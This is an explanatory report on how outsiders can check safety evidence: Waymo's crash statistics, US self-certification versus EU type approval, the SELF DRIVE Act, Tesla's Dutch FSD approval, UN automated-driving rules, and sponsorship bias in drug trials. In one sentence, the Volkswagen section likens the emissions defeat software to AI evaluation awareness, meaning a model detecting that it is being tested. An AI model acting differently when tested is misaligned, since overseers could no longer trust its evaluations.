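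### What outsiders can check in Waymo's figures

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes far more about its safety than federal law requires. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. They reported in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. By September 2025, Waymo had covered 127 million driverless miles and reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and about 80% fewer with any injury.

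Outsiders can check part of this calculation. Waymo lists the crashes it counts in a form that anyone can match with the reports it filed under NHTSA's order, so a reader could find a crash that it reported but left out of its study. The comparison would not reveal a crash that Waymo never reported to NHTSA, as Cruise failed to report the dragging, though police records, insurance claims or witnesses might.

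Waymo supplies the mileage, since regulators don't collect it under the federal order. Waymo's researchers also estimated the human crash rate from police records and traffic data. They had to adjust for the many minor crashes that drivers never report to the police, and too large an adjustment would make the robotaxis look safer by comparison. But the error would have to be very large to reverse the result. If the estimated human crash rate were 50% too high, the robotaxis would still have 70% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 80%.

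Insurance claims offer a partly independent check. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, but its data on human drivers came from an insurer's records rather than police reports.

The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, which works out to about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have more than a one-in-five chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo would need many more miles to show a difference in fatal crashes with any confidence.

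Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles in Texas* (2026) reports that in 2026 one Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another drove into flood water. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles over the flooding incident.

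Waymo's data are still much better evidence than a certificate alone. They cover the product in actual use, and critics can challenge each step of the calculation. But Waymo could collect them only by putting its cars on public roads. A new company has no such record on its first day, and an older one can't assume that its record will hold after a major software update or a move to a city with snow.

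### The case for certifying first and checking later

Owens defends self-certification mainly because it is fast. Carmakers introduced electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking long before any rule required them. Most other countries use type approval, under which a new technology may have to wait until the government writes a standard or sets up a pilot programme. He credits the American approach with attracting much of the world's investment in automated driving.

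NHTSA adds that performance standards let makers find better ways to meet them, whereas requiring every car to suit a particular test can dictate its design. Self-certification also makes the maker clearly responsible for the car, because the maker can't defend a faulty one by saying that an official approved it.

Owens has an interest in this debate. He is the chief legal and policy officer of Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and he led NHTSA when it issued the 2020 notice. Even so, he doesn't think the present system is enough for automated driving. He wants NHTSA to develop a set of traffic situations that such vehicles must handle, and companies to share data on unusual ones. He also praises California's permit programme, which makes companies submit evidence of safety before they may test or deploy driverless cars. He warns that other countries may overtake the United States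 as they and the UN complete their own rules.

His examples of earlier technologies are less reassuring than they seem. Stability control and emergency braking help a human driver, who can usually still steer and brake if they fail, but a driverless car has nobody to take over. Self-certification also worked well for stability control partly because NHTSA eventually wrote an objective test for it, and there is no agreed equivalent yet for driving in traffic. Safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before companies deploy automated systems, according to the Congressional Research Service.

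### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

Congress has considered asking vehicle makers for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first federal statute devoted to automated vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The law firm expects the act to need a safety standard very different from any earlier one. Existing standards rely on measurements, but someone has to judge whether a safety case is convincing.

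A February version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), would ban the sale of an automated driving system unless its maker had developed a safety case. The maker would have to describe the system's hardware and software, the conditions in which it can drive, its hazard analyses and its performance. It would also have to explain how the system detects pedestrians, obeys traffic laws and comes to a safe stop. Each version of the system would need its own safety case.

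This would be a real improvement on the current rules, which require no such argument. But the maker would set the criteria for judging its own system's performance. The bill also makes it optional for the maker to describe how it manages software changes, monitors cars in use and investigates incidents. The January draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), expressly required the maker to include its "verification and validation process", meaning how it checked that the system was built correctly and did its job. The February version dropped those words but still calls for the engineering methods used to assess performance.

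Under H.R.7390, NHTSA would see the safety case only if it asked for it, and the maker could start selling without waiting for a review. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, objects that the government would not have to verify a safety case before deployment, according to AlgeriaTech News' *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. The association compares the bill with the rule on electronic devices that log truckers' hours. Manufacturers certified those devices themselves, and some of the devices proved vulnerable to cyberattack.

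The February text would improve the crash data by requiring makers to report their automated mileage every quarter for at least five years. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates without relying on companies to volunteer the figures. In exchange, the existing crash-reporting order would no longer apply to automated vehicles. Makers would get at least 30 days to report a crash, even a fatal one, so a company in Cruise's position could take weeks to give NHTSA its first written account.

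States could not demand their own reports of the same crashes or ban the sale of a system that had a safety case. They would keep control of traffic laws, registration and some aspects of how vehicles operate, except where these concern the driving system's performance. It is unclear whether California could still suspend a permit for the reasons it gave in the Cruise case.

The bill advanced from a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). By June the full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached agreement (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Its leaders hoped to add the measure to a larger transportation bill. That bill was still in dispute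 in November, when campaigners were petitioning Democrats to abandon it (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

A separate proposal for automated trucks and buses has had more support. The House transportation committee approved it in May, as part of a wider bill, by 62 votes to 2. Peters and colleagues explain that it would also require a safety case, but the maker would have to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Under the February text for cars, the maker need only support its own conclusion that the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". A regulator could compare a truck maker's claim with human crash rates, much as outsiders now do with Waymo's claims. It would have more trouble proving a carmaker wrong, because the February text doesn't specify how safe a car must be.

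## Does type approval make a carmaker's evidence more independent?

Type approval requires an outside check before a new car is first sold, unlike American self-certification. In the European Union, however, the carmaker chooses the approval authority, pays for the tests and supplies much of the evidence, so type approval makes the evidence only partly independent.

### From application to sale

The carmaker chooses an EU country, applies to its approval authority and submits a file describing the model. It may apply in only one country for each model.

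A technical service then tests a sample car or watches the maker run the tests in the maker's own facilities. The technical service is a laboratory or inspection body, such as one of Germany's TÜV companies, that the authority has designated and the maker pays. For some requirements, the law lets the maker's own accredited laboratory act as the technical service.

The authority also inspects how the maker will keep later cars identical to the approved sample, and it returns from time to time to check. The maker issues a certificate with each car declaring that the car matches the approved type. Other EU countries must normally accept the approval without repeating the tests.

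Under type approval, a technical service usually tests a car that the maker has supplied, so the maker has more control over the sample than it does when NHTSA buys the car itself. But every model has to pass the European tests, while NHTSA tests only a selection.

Carmakers may choose an authority for its expertise, its language or its shorter waiting times. They may also choose one they expect to be lenient, and an authority that wants their business has a reason to avoid being stricter than the others. Because approval in one EU country allows a car to be sold in all of them, a lenient authority can put drivers in 26 other countries at risk.

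### How Volkswagen passed the tests

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected official emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car drives on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The software tracked signals such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. When these matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and some models emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. AI researchers often compare this software with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested.

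European authorities had approved these cars, and so had the United States, where emissions are an exception to the self-certification of vehicles. A maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a car there, and it normally supplies the test results itself. Prior approval failed on both continents. The authorities used a predictable test, so even a technical service that ran it honestly would have got a clean result.

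Outsiders found the problem by testing cars on the road instead of in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in the United States with portable equipment. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both cars had passed in a California laboratory.

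For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for its cars' high emissions, and it recalled cars for a supposed fix. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and still found high emissions. The EPA and California refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels without an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The power to withhold the next approval helped to end a fraud that the approval system had missed for years.

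Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, was the EU's main reform of type approval after the scandal. Each country must test at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations a year, and at least a fifth of these tests must concern emissions. The European Commission reviews the work of national authorities and can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. Separate rules made road tests with portable equipment part of emissions approval.

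Europe has added checks after approval, much like NHTSA's, to its system of prior approval. But a country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year, roughly Germany's number, is required to run only 70 tests across all models and requirements. Carmakers also still choose the approval authority and pay the technical service.

### Tesla's application to the Dutch authority

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes on motorways and city streets. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be ready to take over, and they remain responsible for the car.

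FSD relies on a neural network that learned to drive from human examples, and it breaks parts of UN Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance. Article 39 of the EU regulation allows exemptions for such technology. *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), lists the conditions. The maker must explain why its technology conflicts with the rules, describe the effects on safety, and present test results proving that it is at least as safe as the rules require.

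Tesla's published evidence file, *Article 39*, lists five exemptions. Tesla wanted the system to be allowed to begin manoeuvres without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, both on motorways and on other roads. It also wanted the system to be allowed to begin manoeuvres after detecting an inattentive driver, to corner harder than the rules allow, and in some cases to exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

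RDW's review went well beyond this file. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the review took over 18 months and included more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, using RDW's own equipment. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, checked how Tesla had collected its data, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics. Since the approval, it has required monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones.

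### What Tesla's studies could show

In a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), seven traffic-safety researchers examined the methods of Tesla's European studies. They concluded that the studies could not support Tesla's claims about crashes and contained no evidence that Full Self-Driving prevents deaths.

One problem was the small amount of driving with FSD. Tesla reported about 756,000 European miles with FSD in 2025, compared with some 8.9 billion in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Its engineering fleet eventually covered 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD, but the true rate of such collisions could still plausibly be as high as one every 264,000 miles (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

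Tesla also compared its own professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving manually. Trained drivers know the system better and may take over sooner when it makes a mistake, so the comparison can't separate the software's performance from the supervising driver's skill.

Crashes were too rare to compare, so Tesla counted other events, including hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and indicator use. The researchers thought hard braking was a better proxy than honking or indicator use, but said its relation to crash rates was not well established either. Also, only the driver can sound the horn, and Tesla trains its engineering drivers to intervene as little as possible, so they would probably honk less than other drivers even if FSD drove no better.

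Tesla disclosed some unfavourable details. On small local roads in Europe, automatic emergency braking activated slightly more often with FSD than in manually driven cars, although the 37 recorded events were too few to show a real difference.

Tesla has far more American data. It reported that, over nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, Teslas using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It acknowledged that it could not adjust for weather, time of day or traffic, all of which may affect when drivers switch the system on. RDW also said that the American and European versions of the software were not comparable, which makes these figures even weaker evidence about safety in Europe.

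Tesla sometimes gave regulators even weaker statistics. *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (Kirkham and Mannes) reports that Tesla told Swedish officials that cars using FSD travel over seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Tesla reached such figures by comparing FSD crashes severe enough to trigger airbags with a national crash rate that included much milder ones. RDW replied that it did not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval, according to *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

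In September 2026 Tesla published better European data, from a much larger sample of ordinary drivers. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports a claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes over 63 million miles driven by customers in five countries. But customers still choose when to use FSD, and the distance, about half of Waymo's, is too short to establish an effect on deaths.

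### Pressure for a lighter review

The correspondence Reuters obtained also shows that Tesla tried to influence how RDW examined FSD. Tesla repeatedly asked for a less intensive review and had some success in setting the terms and methods of the tests, Claims Journal reports. It also objected to a €365,000 bill, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). That is about €9 for each of the nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas that had the system by June.

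RDW staff were often conciliatory in their replies and wrote of "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on automated-vehicle regulation who read the exchanges for Reuters were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that it assesses every maker's systems "objectively and independently" and that contact with manufacturers is routine.

An authority can't test such complex software well without understanding how it works, so some closeness to the maker is hard to avoid. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say this kind of approval requires close collaboration between the authority, the technical service and the maker, and they advise makers to get in touch as early as possible. But the maker shouldn't decide which tests count, because it could then steer the authority away from the system's weaknesses.

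Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because RDW has not published its test results. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* describes an April 2025 email in which Tesla asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document. Tesla said it could not provide more information until RDW had settled the matter. RDW cites its duty to protect commercial secrets and says it decides for itself what to withhold.

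The secrecy matters because RDW's own tests are the best answer to criticism of Tesla's studies. If the tests were thorough, the approval could be sound even though Tesla's crash claims were not. RDW first called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" and later "at least as safe", but published no data for either claim. The data comparison it has described was between FSD and recent Teslas without it, not other companies' systems.

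RDW has also said that cars using FSD had covered about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads by June "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define a relevant incident. Average American drivers would have only about 0.2 fatal accidents over that distance.

### Other countries and the EU vote

An approval under Article 39 is at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other countries may recognise it, and EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population.

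Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). By early December twelve countries had recognised it, most recently Italy. These decisions add little independent evidence because they rest largely on RDW's work. In a June letter, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had urged ministers to wait until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered its safety questions.

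Other authorities were more critical. France said it would not approve FSD in its current form because of speeding and weak driver monitoring. Finland's agency said the system often made safer decisions than a human, but doubted that drivers could take over safely after a sudden mistake. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended a vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the feature that let drivers set a margin above the speed limit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*. In September a Belgian safety group found that the system often misread speed limits, Claims Journal reports.

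RDW originally accepted a margin of up to 50% over the speed limit. On 3 November it announced that it had approved Tesla's request to cut this to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The lower cap should reduce deliberate speeding, but it can't correct a misread sign. If the car misread a 50 km/h limit as 70, the 10% margin could still let it drive at 77.

Tesla made other changes to meet regulators' concerns, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026). The margin now returns to zero whenever the car starts, drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and warnings about inattention come earlier. Tesla also renamed the system in Europe from "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving". The Commission has indicated that all parties still think further technical changes are needed before EU-wide approval.

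The member states' committee did not vote at two earlier meetings. Its next meeting, where it may vote, has moved from 1 to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

The need for a vote gave sceptical countries influence they would not have had over an ordinary type approval. While Tesla still needed their support, it changed a feature that RDW had accepted. A second authority can therefore improve on the first one's work, but only if it can refuse approval and has enough information to form its own view.

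### The UN rules on automated driving

Tesla's system needs a human supervisor. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving. One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, is meant for countries that use type approval. The other, a global technical regulation, can also serve countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States.

According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring of vehicles in use. Auditors must examine the safety management system, which is the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards from design until the vehicles leave service.

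The safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Its evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and public roads, and the maker must show that the simulations are credible. After launch, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems to the authorities. The vehicles must also record safety data.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* says the driving system must drive at least as safely as a competent human. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the global text sets no numerical performance requirements. The law firm thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

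The same safety case can therefore receive very different scrutiny. Under type approval, an authority must accept the case before the maker can sell the vehicle. A country that uses self-certification could let the maker start selling without any review, as the SELF DRIVE Act would.

Even under type approval, only one authority may look closely at a carmaker's evidence. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether countries that merely receive an approval would also have the authorities' powers under the draft regulation, and that the British representative said only the country granting it would. Carmakers will therefore have the same reason as before to choose their authority carefully.

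### What the approver of a safety case verifies

An approver can't measure the risk of a rare crash with its own tests. If it runs 1,000 test drives of 10 miles each without a dangerous failure, it can be 95% confident only that such failures happen less than once every 3,300 miles or so. American drivers have roughly one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles. To show that a system matches human drivers, the approver has to rely on the carmaker's much larger body of simulations and road data.

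An approver can check whether a carmaker's evidence is reliable with far fewer tests than the carmaker ran. Suppose a carmaker reports that its system passed thousands of simulated situations, but 5% of those passes are false. If the approver picks 60 of those situations at random and recreates them on a track, it has about a 95% chance of including at least one false pass. This works only if the approver chooses the situations itself and the track test is accurate enough to reveal the failure.

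Such checks would not reveal a danger that the maker never thought of. If a safety case left out the kind of misread collision that led a Cruise robotaxi to drag a pedestrian, the approver could repeat every listed test and still miss it. The approver needs people who can look for omitted hazards and design their own tests.

An audit of a safety management system has a similar limit. Auditors can confirm that a company investigates incidents and that its engineers can stop a release, but they can't infer from good procedures that the software is safe.

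The approver must decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable. Two competent authorities could examine the same evidence and disagree, as European regulators have over Tesla. If approvers published their reasons, others could see whether a disagreement was about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

### Comparing outcomes in Europe and the United States

No study has cleanly compared the safety of cars under type approval and self-certification. The nearest comparison is of the standards themselves. In 2015, researchers from the University of Michigan and Chalmers University in Sweden, with funding from carmakers, studied injuries in vehicles built to European and American rules. European models protected people better in frontal and side crashes, and American models did better in rollovers. These differences may come from what the rules require rather than from who certifies the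 vehicle.

Some failures got past both systems. Volkswagen's diesels had government approval in Europe and America, and carmakers sold vehicles with Takata's dangerous airbags on both continents. These cases show that neither approach reliably catches concealed faults, but they don't show which misses more.

Death rates don't settle the question, because many other factors affect them. In 2024 about 44 people per million died on the EU's roads, compared with about 115 per million in the United States. Americans drive much more per person, which accounts for part of the gap. The two places also differ in speeds, road design, vehicle size, seat-belt use and drink-driving.

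Defects that a certification system could have caught cause only a small share of deaths, so even a large improvement in certification might barely change the total. Both systems are decades old and neither side has switched, so there is no before-and-after comparison. Researchers would learn more by buying the same models on both continents, testing them against the rules they are supposed to meet, and counting how many fail.

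## How much does company sponsorship change the results of drug trials?

Researchers can measure the effect of sponsorship more directly in medicine than in car safety, because companies, governments and universities often test the same drugs. Company-funded trials report favourable results about a quarter more often than other trials. Some of that gap reflects differences in what companies choose to test. But in psychiatry, where researchers have made one of the closest comparisons, a large gap remains after they account for those differences, and much of it seems to come from unfavourable trials that were never published in a journal.

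### The gap between company-funded and other trials

The best-known estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It gathered 75 papers that each compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

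Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of company-funded studies would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

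The conclusions of company-funded studies also matched their results 17% less often, which suggests that some authors made weaker results sound better than they were.

Reviewers usually judge a trial with a checklist that includes whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether many dropped out, and whether patients and doctors were "blinded" (unaware of who was taking what). Company-funded studies did as well as others on most of these points and better on blinding. Cochrane concluded that standard checks like these cannot explain the gap.

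This can happen because the checklist mainly covers how well researchers carried out a trial. A company can run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak rival. A reviewer also can't learn about a company's unpublished trials by closely reading a published one.

### Better drugs or easier comparisons?

Companies and public bodies test different things, which could explain some of the gap between their results. If companies fund the most promising drugs, their trials will succeed more often even if everyone involved is scrupulous. Statisticians call this confounding: the funder and the result are linked because both depend on something else, here the quality of the drug. Sismondo argues that the gap must be bias because other funders have no reason to skew results in any consistent direction, but that reasoning doesn't rule out confounding.

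Companies and public funders run different trials, on different budgets. In an analysis of cancer research, Kartal Allen (2026) found that companies were generally more likely to study single-drug treatments. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a company's final-stage trial. Trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research cost about £1.3 million on average.

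A company may also choose an easier comparison, such as a placebo, an older drug or a low dose of a competitor's drug. The result can be accurate and still mislead a doctor choosing between two good drugs. Unlike testing a promising drug, choosing an easier comparison is a form of bias, and the Cochrane ratios cannot separate their effects.

### The same drugs with different funders

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, removed most of this confounding by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. She assembled 586 randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, 509 of them published. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer had paid for the trial or had ties to one of the trial's authors.

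The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and later funded trials against Prozac, a best-seller made by Eli Lilly. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, because Effexor would have won at most one of them about 12% of the time even if funding made no difference.

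Oostrom therefore looked for the same pattern across all the drug pairs in her data. One pair was paroxetine, another antidepressant, and a placebo. In trials with ties to paroxetine's maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on the placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials without such ties, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the two leads, or 14 points.

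Across the published trials, sponsorship raised a drug's measured benefit by 0.17 standard deviations. The average lead over the placebo, or over the weakest treatment in the trial, was 0.35 standard deviations, so a sponsored drug's advantage would shrink by about half without the sponsorship effect. Sponsorship also made a drug 28 percentage points more likely to come out best in its trial.

Oostrom confirmed that companies fund more effective drugs and pick weaker competitors, but her comparison rules out both explanations. It can't rule out every other difference, because nobody assigned funders to trials at random. For example, sponsored trials took place about four years earlier. When she adjusted for how long each drug had been on the market, the effect fell to 0.14. It fell to 0.10 when she gave larger trials more weight, and for antipsychotics alone it was not statistically significant.

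The effect was larger, at 0.25, among drug pairs that only industry had tested. One would expect this if rival companies tend to report results that suit them, because they have opposite interests in the same comparison. A regulator that has a trial from each company can treat a large disagreement between the two trials as a warning.

### Missing trials and preregistration

Oostrom then looked for the cause. Differences in the trials' length, dose and size, and in their patients' age, sex and illness, explained only about 4% of the effect, though this estimate is imprecise and the true share could be as high as 45%. She had no data on some features of the trials' design, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

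Selective publication explained more of the sponsorship effect. Among sponsored drugs, each extra standard deviation of measured benefit made publication 15 percentage points more likely. Among unsponsored drugs, the increase was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Companies' good results were more likely than their bad ones to reach a journal, which inflates the evidence just as filing only the best of several test results would.

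The share of the sponsorship effect that publication bias explains depends on how many trials are missing. The effect fell by 20% when Oostrom added the unpublished trials she had found. It fell by about half when she assumed that each of those represented four trials that had taken place, and by about 90% when she assumed the same of every trial in her data, published or not. She had some basis for the last assumption, since her data contained results for only 23% of the 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. But she also had to assume that the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones she found. Her figures suggest that publication bias is the leading explanation, but its exact share is uncertain.

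If missing trials are the problem, preregistration should help, because a company cannot easily hide a trial it has already announced. In 2005 leading medical journals began to require preregistration as a condition of publication. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 in earlier trials and about 0.07 in those published after 2005. The timing suggests that preregistration helped, but it may not account for the whole drop, because a 2007 US law also required companies to report results and attitudes to secrecy were changing.

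Oostrom estimates that without the sponsorship effect, the share of drugs in her sample with FDA approval would drop from 77% to 70%. The actual drop may be smaller. If most of the effect comes from trials that journals never published, it should distort the FDA's view much less than a doctor's, because the FDA sees those trials.

### What the FDA saw and doctors did not

A company that wants approval for a new drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, while doctors mostly rely on journals. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it begins, so a company can't hide a trial from the agency or quietly change the trial's measure of success.

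*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
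| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

Published articles covered 51 trials, and 48 of them (94%) looked positive. The FDA's files contained 74 trials, of which 51% were positive. The average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, an inflation of 32%. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

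Because both records describe the same trials, the difference comes from reporting rather than from better drugs or easier comparisons. This design can't show whether companies withheld papers or journals rejected them. It also can't detect bias in how companies designed or ran the trials, because such bias would also affect the FDA's figure of 0.31.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA considered 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals had published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, journals published seven (47%) with their disappointing results clearly reported, compared with 11% for the older drugs on a slightly revised count.

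Six of the remaining eight trials were unpublished. The other two appeared in one article, which combined their data, did not use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out, and led with a positive result. Readers had to reach the fifth page of the results section to learn that neither trial had succeeded on its own.

Publication inflated the benefit of the newer antidepressants by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older ones. The sample is small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone. Turner and colleagues found no reporting bias for the two most recent drugs. They think new rules on registration and reporting probably played a major role in the decrease, but they note that antidepressants had attracted lawsuits and bad publicity, which might have changed companies' behaviour even without the rules.

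### Who controls a company-funded trial

A drug company usually does more than fund a trial. Sismondo reports that 70% to 75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research organisations, which are firms hired to run them, rather than to independent researchers as grants. Company statisticians often analyse the data, and hired writers may draft the article that academics then sign.

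A company with this much control can influence the result by choosing the rival drug, the doses, the patients, the length of the trial and the definition of success. Sismondo notes that Merck used most of these techniques in trials of its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). A company can also describe weak results generously, or publish the results of a good trial several times in different combinations so that they look like more evidence than they are.

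Outright misconduct also occurs. Documents from a lawsuit over the antidepressant citalopram showed that Forest Laboratories employees had published conclusions about the drug's efficacy and safety that the trial data could not support.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 trials. Companies were the only funders of 303 trials, and conclusions favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of these. Companies shared the cost of another 106, where the figure was 80%.

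These percentages are weak evidence of bias on their own. The survey has no comparison group of trials run without company money, because those trials have no sponsor to favour. Doctors may also cite a trial more often because its treatment worked, which would raise the share of successes in any list of highly cited trials. The gap between 92% and 80% could reflect bias, but it could also arise because public bodies that share the cost of a trial may prefer to test treatments whose value is more doubtful.

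The survey is more useful on what outsiders can check. They could usually find out what a company had planned to do but could hardly ever reanalyse its data. Among trials funded only by companies, 92% made the full protocol available, compared with 72% of the rest. But only one of the 303 trials had already made its data available to other researchers, and in 37% company analysts alone had analysed the data.

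### Studies that found little or no effect

Some careful comparisons have found no clear effect of sponsorship. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials. Each study compared trials within the same meta-analysis, a statistical summary of trials that ask much the same question. This reduces confounding across many areas of medicine, though Oostrom's matching of drug pairs is a stricter control.

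In this comparison, a ratio below 1 means that company-funded trials showed larger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so the data fit a moderate exaggeration or none at all.

Studies that looked only at who paid for the trial gave a ratio of 1.06, which is no sign of exaggerated benefits. The ratio was 0.88 in studies that looked at whether the funder was likely to have influenced the trial, meaning that trials at high risk of influence exaggerated benefits by about 12%. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this split in advance but want others to confirm the difference. If it is confirmed, a regulator should ask who designed the trial and analysed the data as well as who paid for it.

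Some of the same researchers had already begun building a larger database, which Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues describe in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials* (2021). It covers 6,841 trials and includes unpublished information on funding. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the database, presented at the Peer Review Congress, gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), which does point to exaggeration in company-funded trials.

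Classifying trials only by whether a company paid may also hide some of the effect. If the maker of drug A funds one trial against drug B and the maker of B funds another, both count as commercial, and their biases can cancel out. Oostrom avoided this by recording which drug each funder had an interest in.

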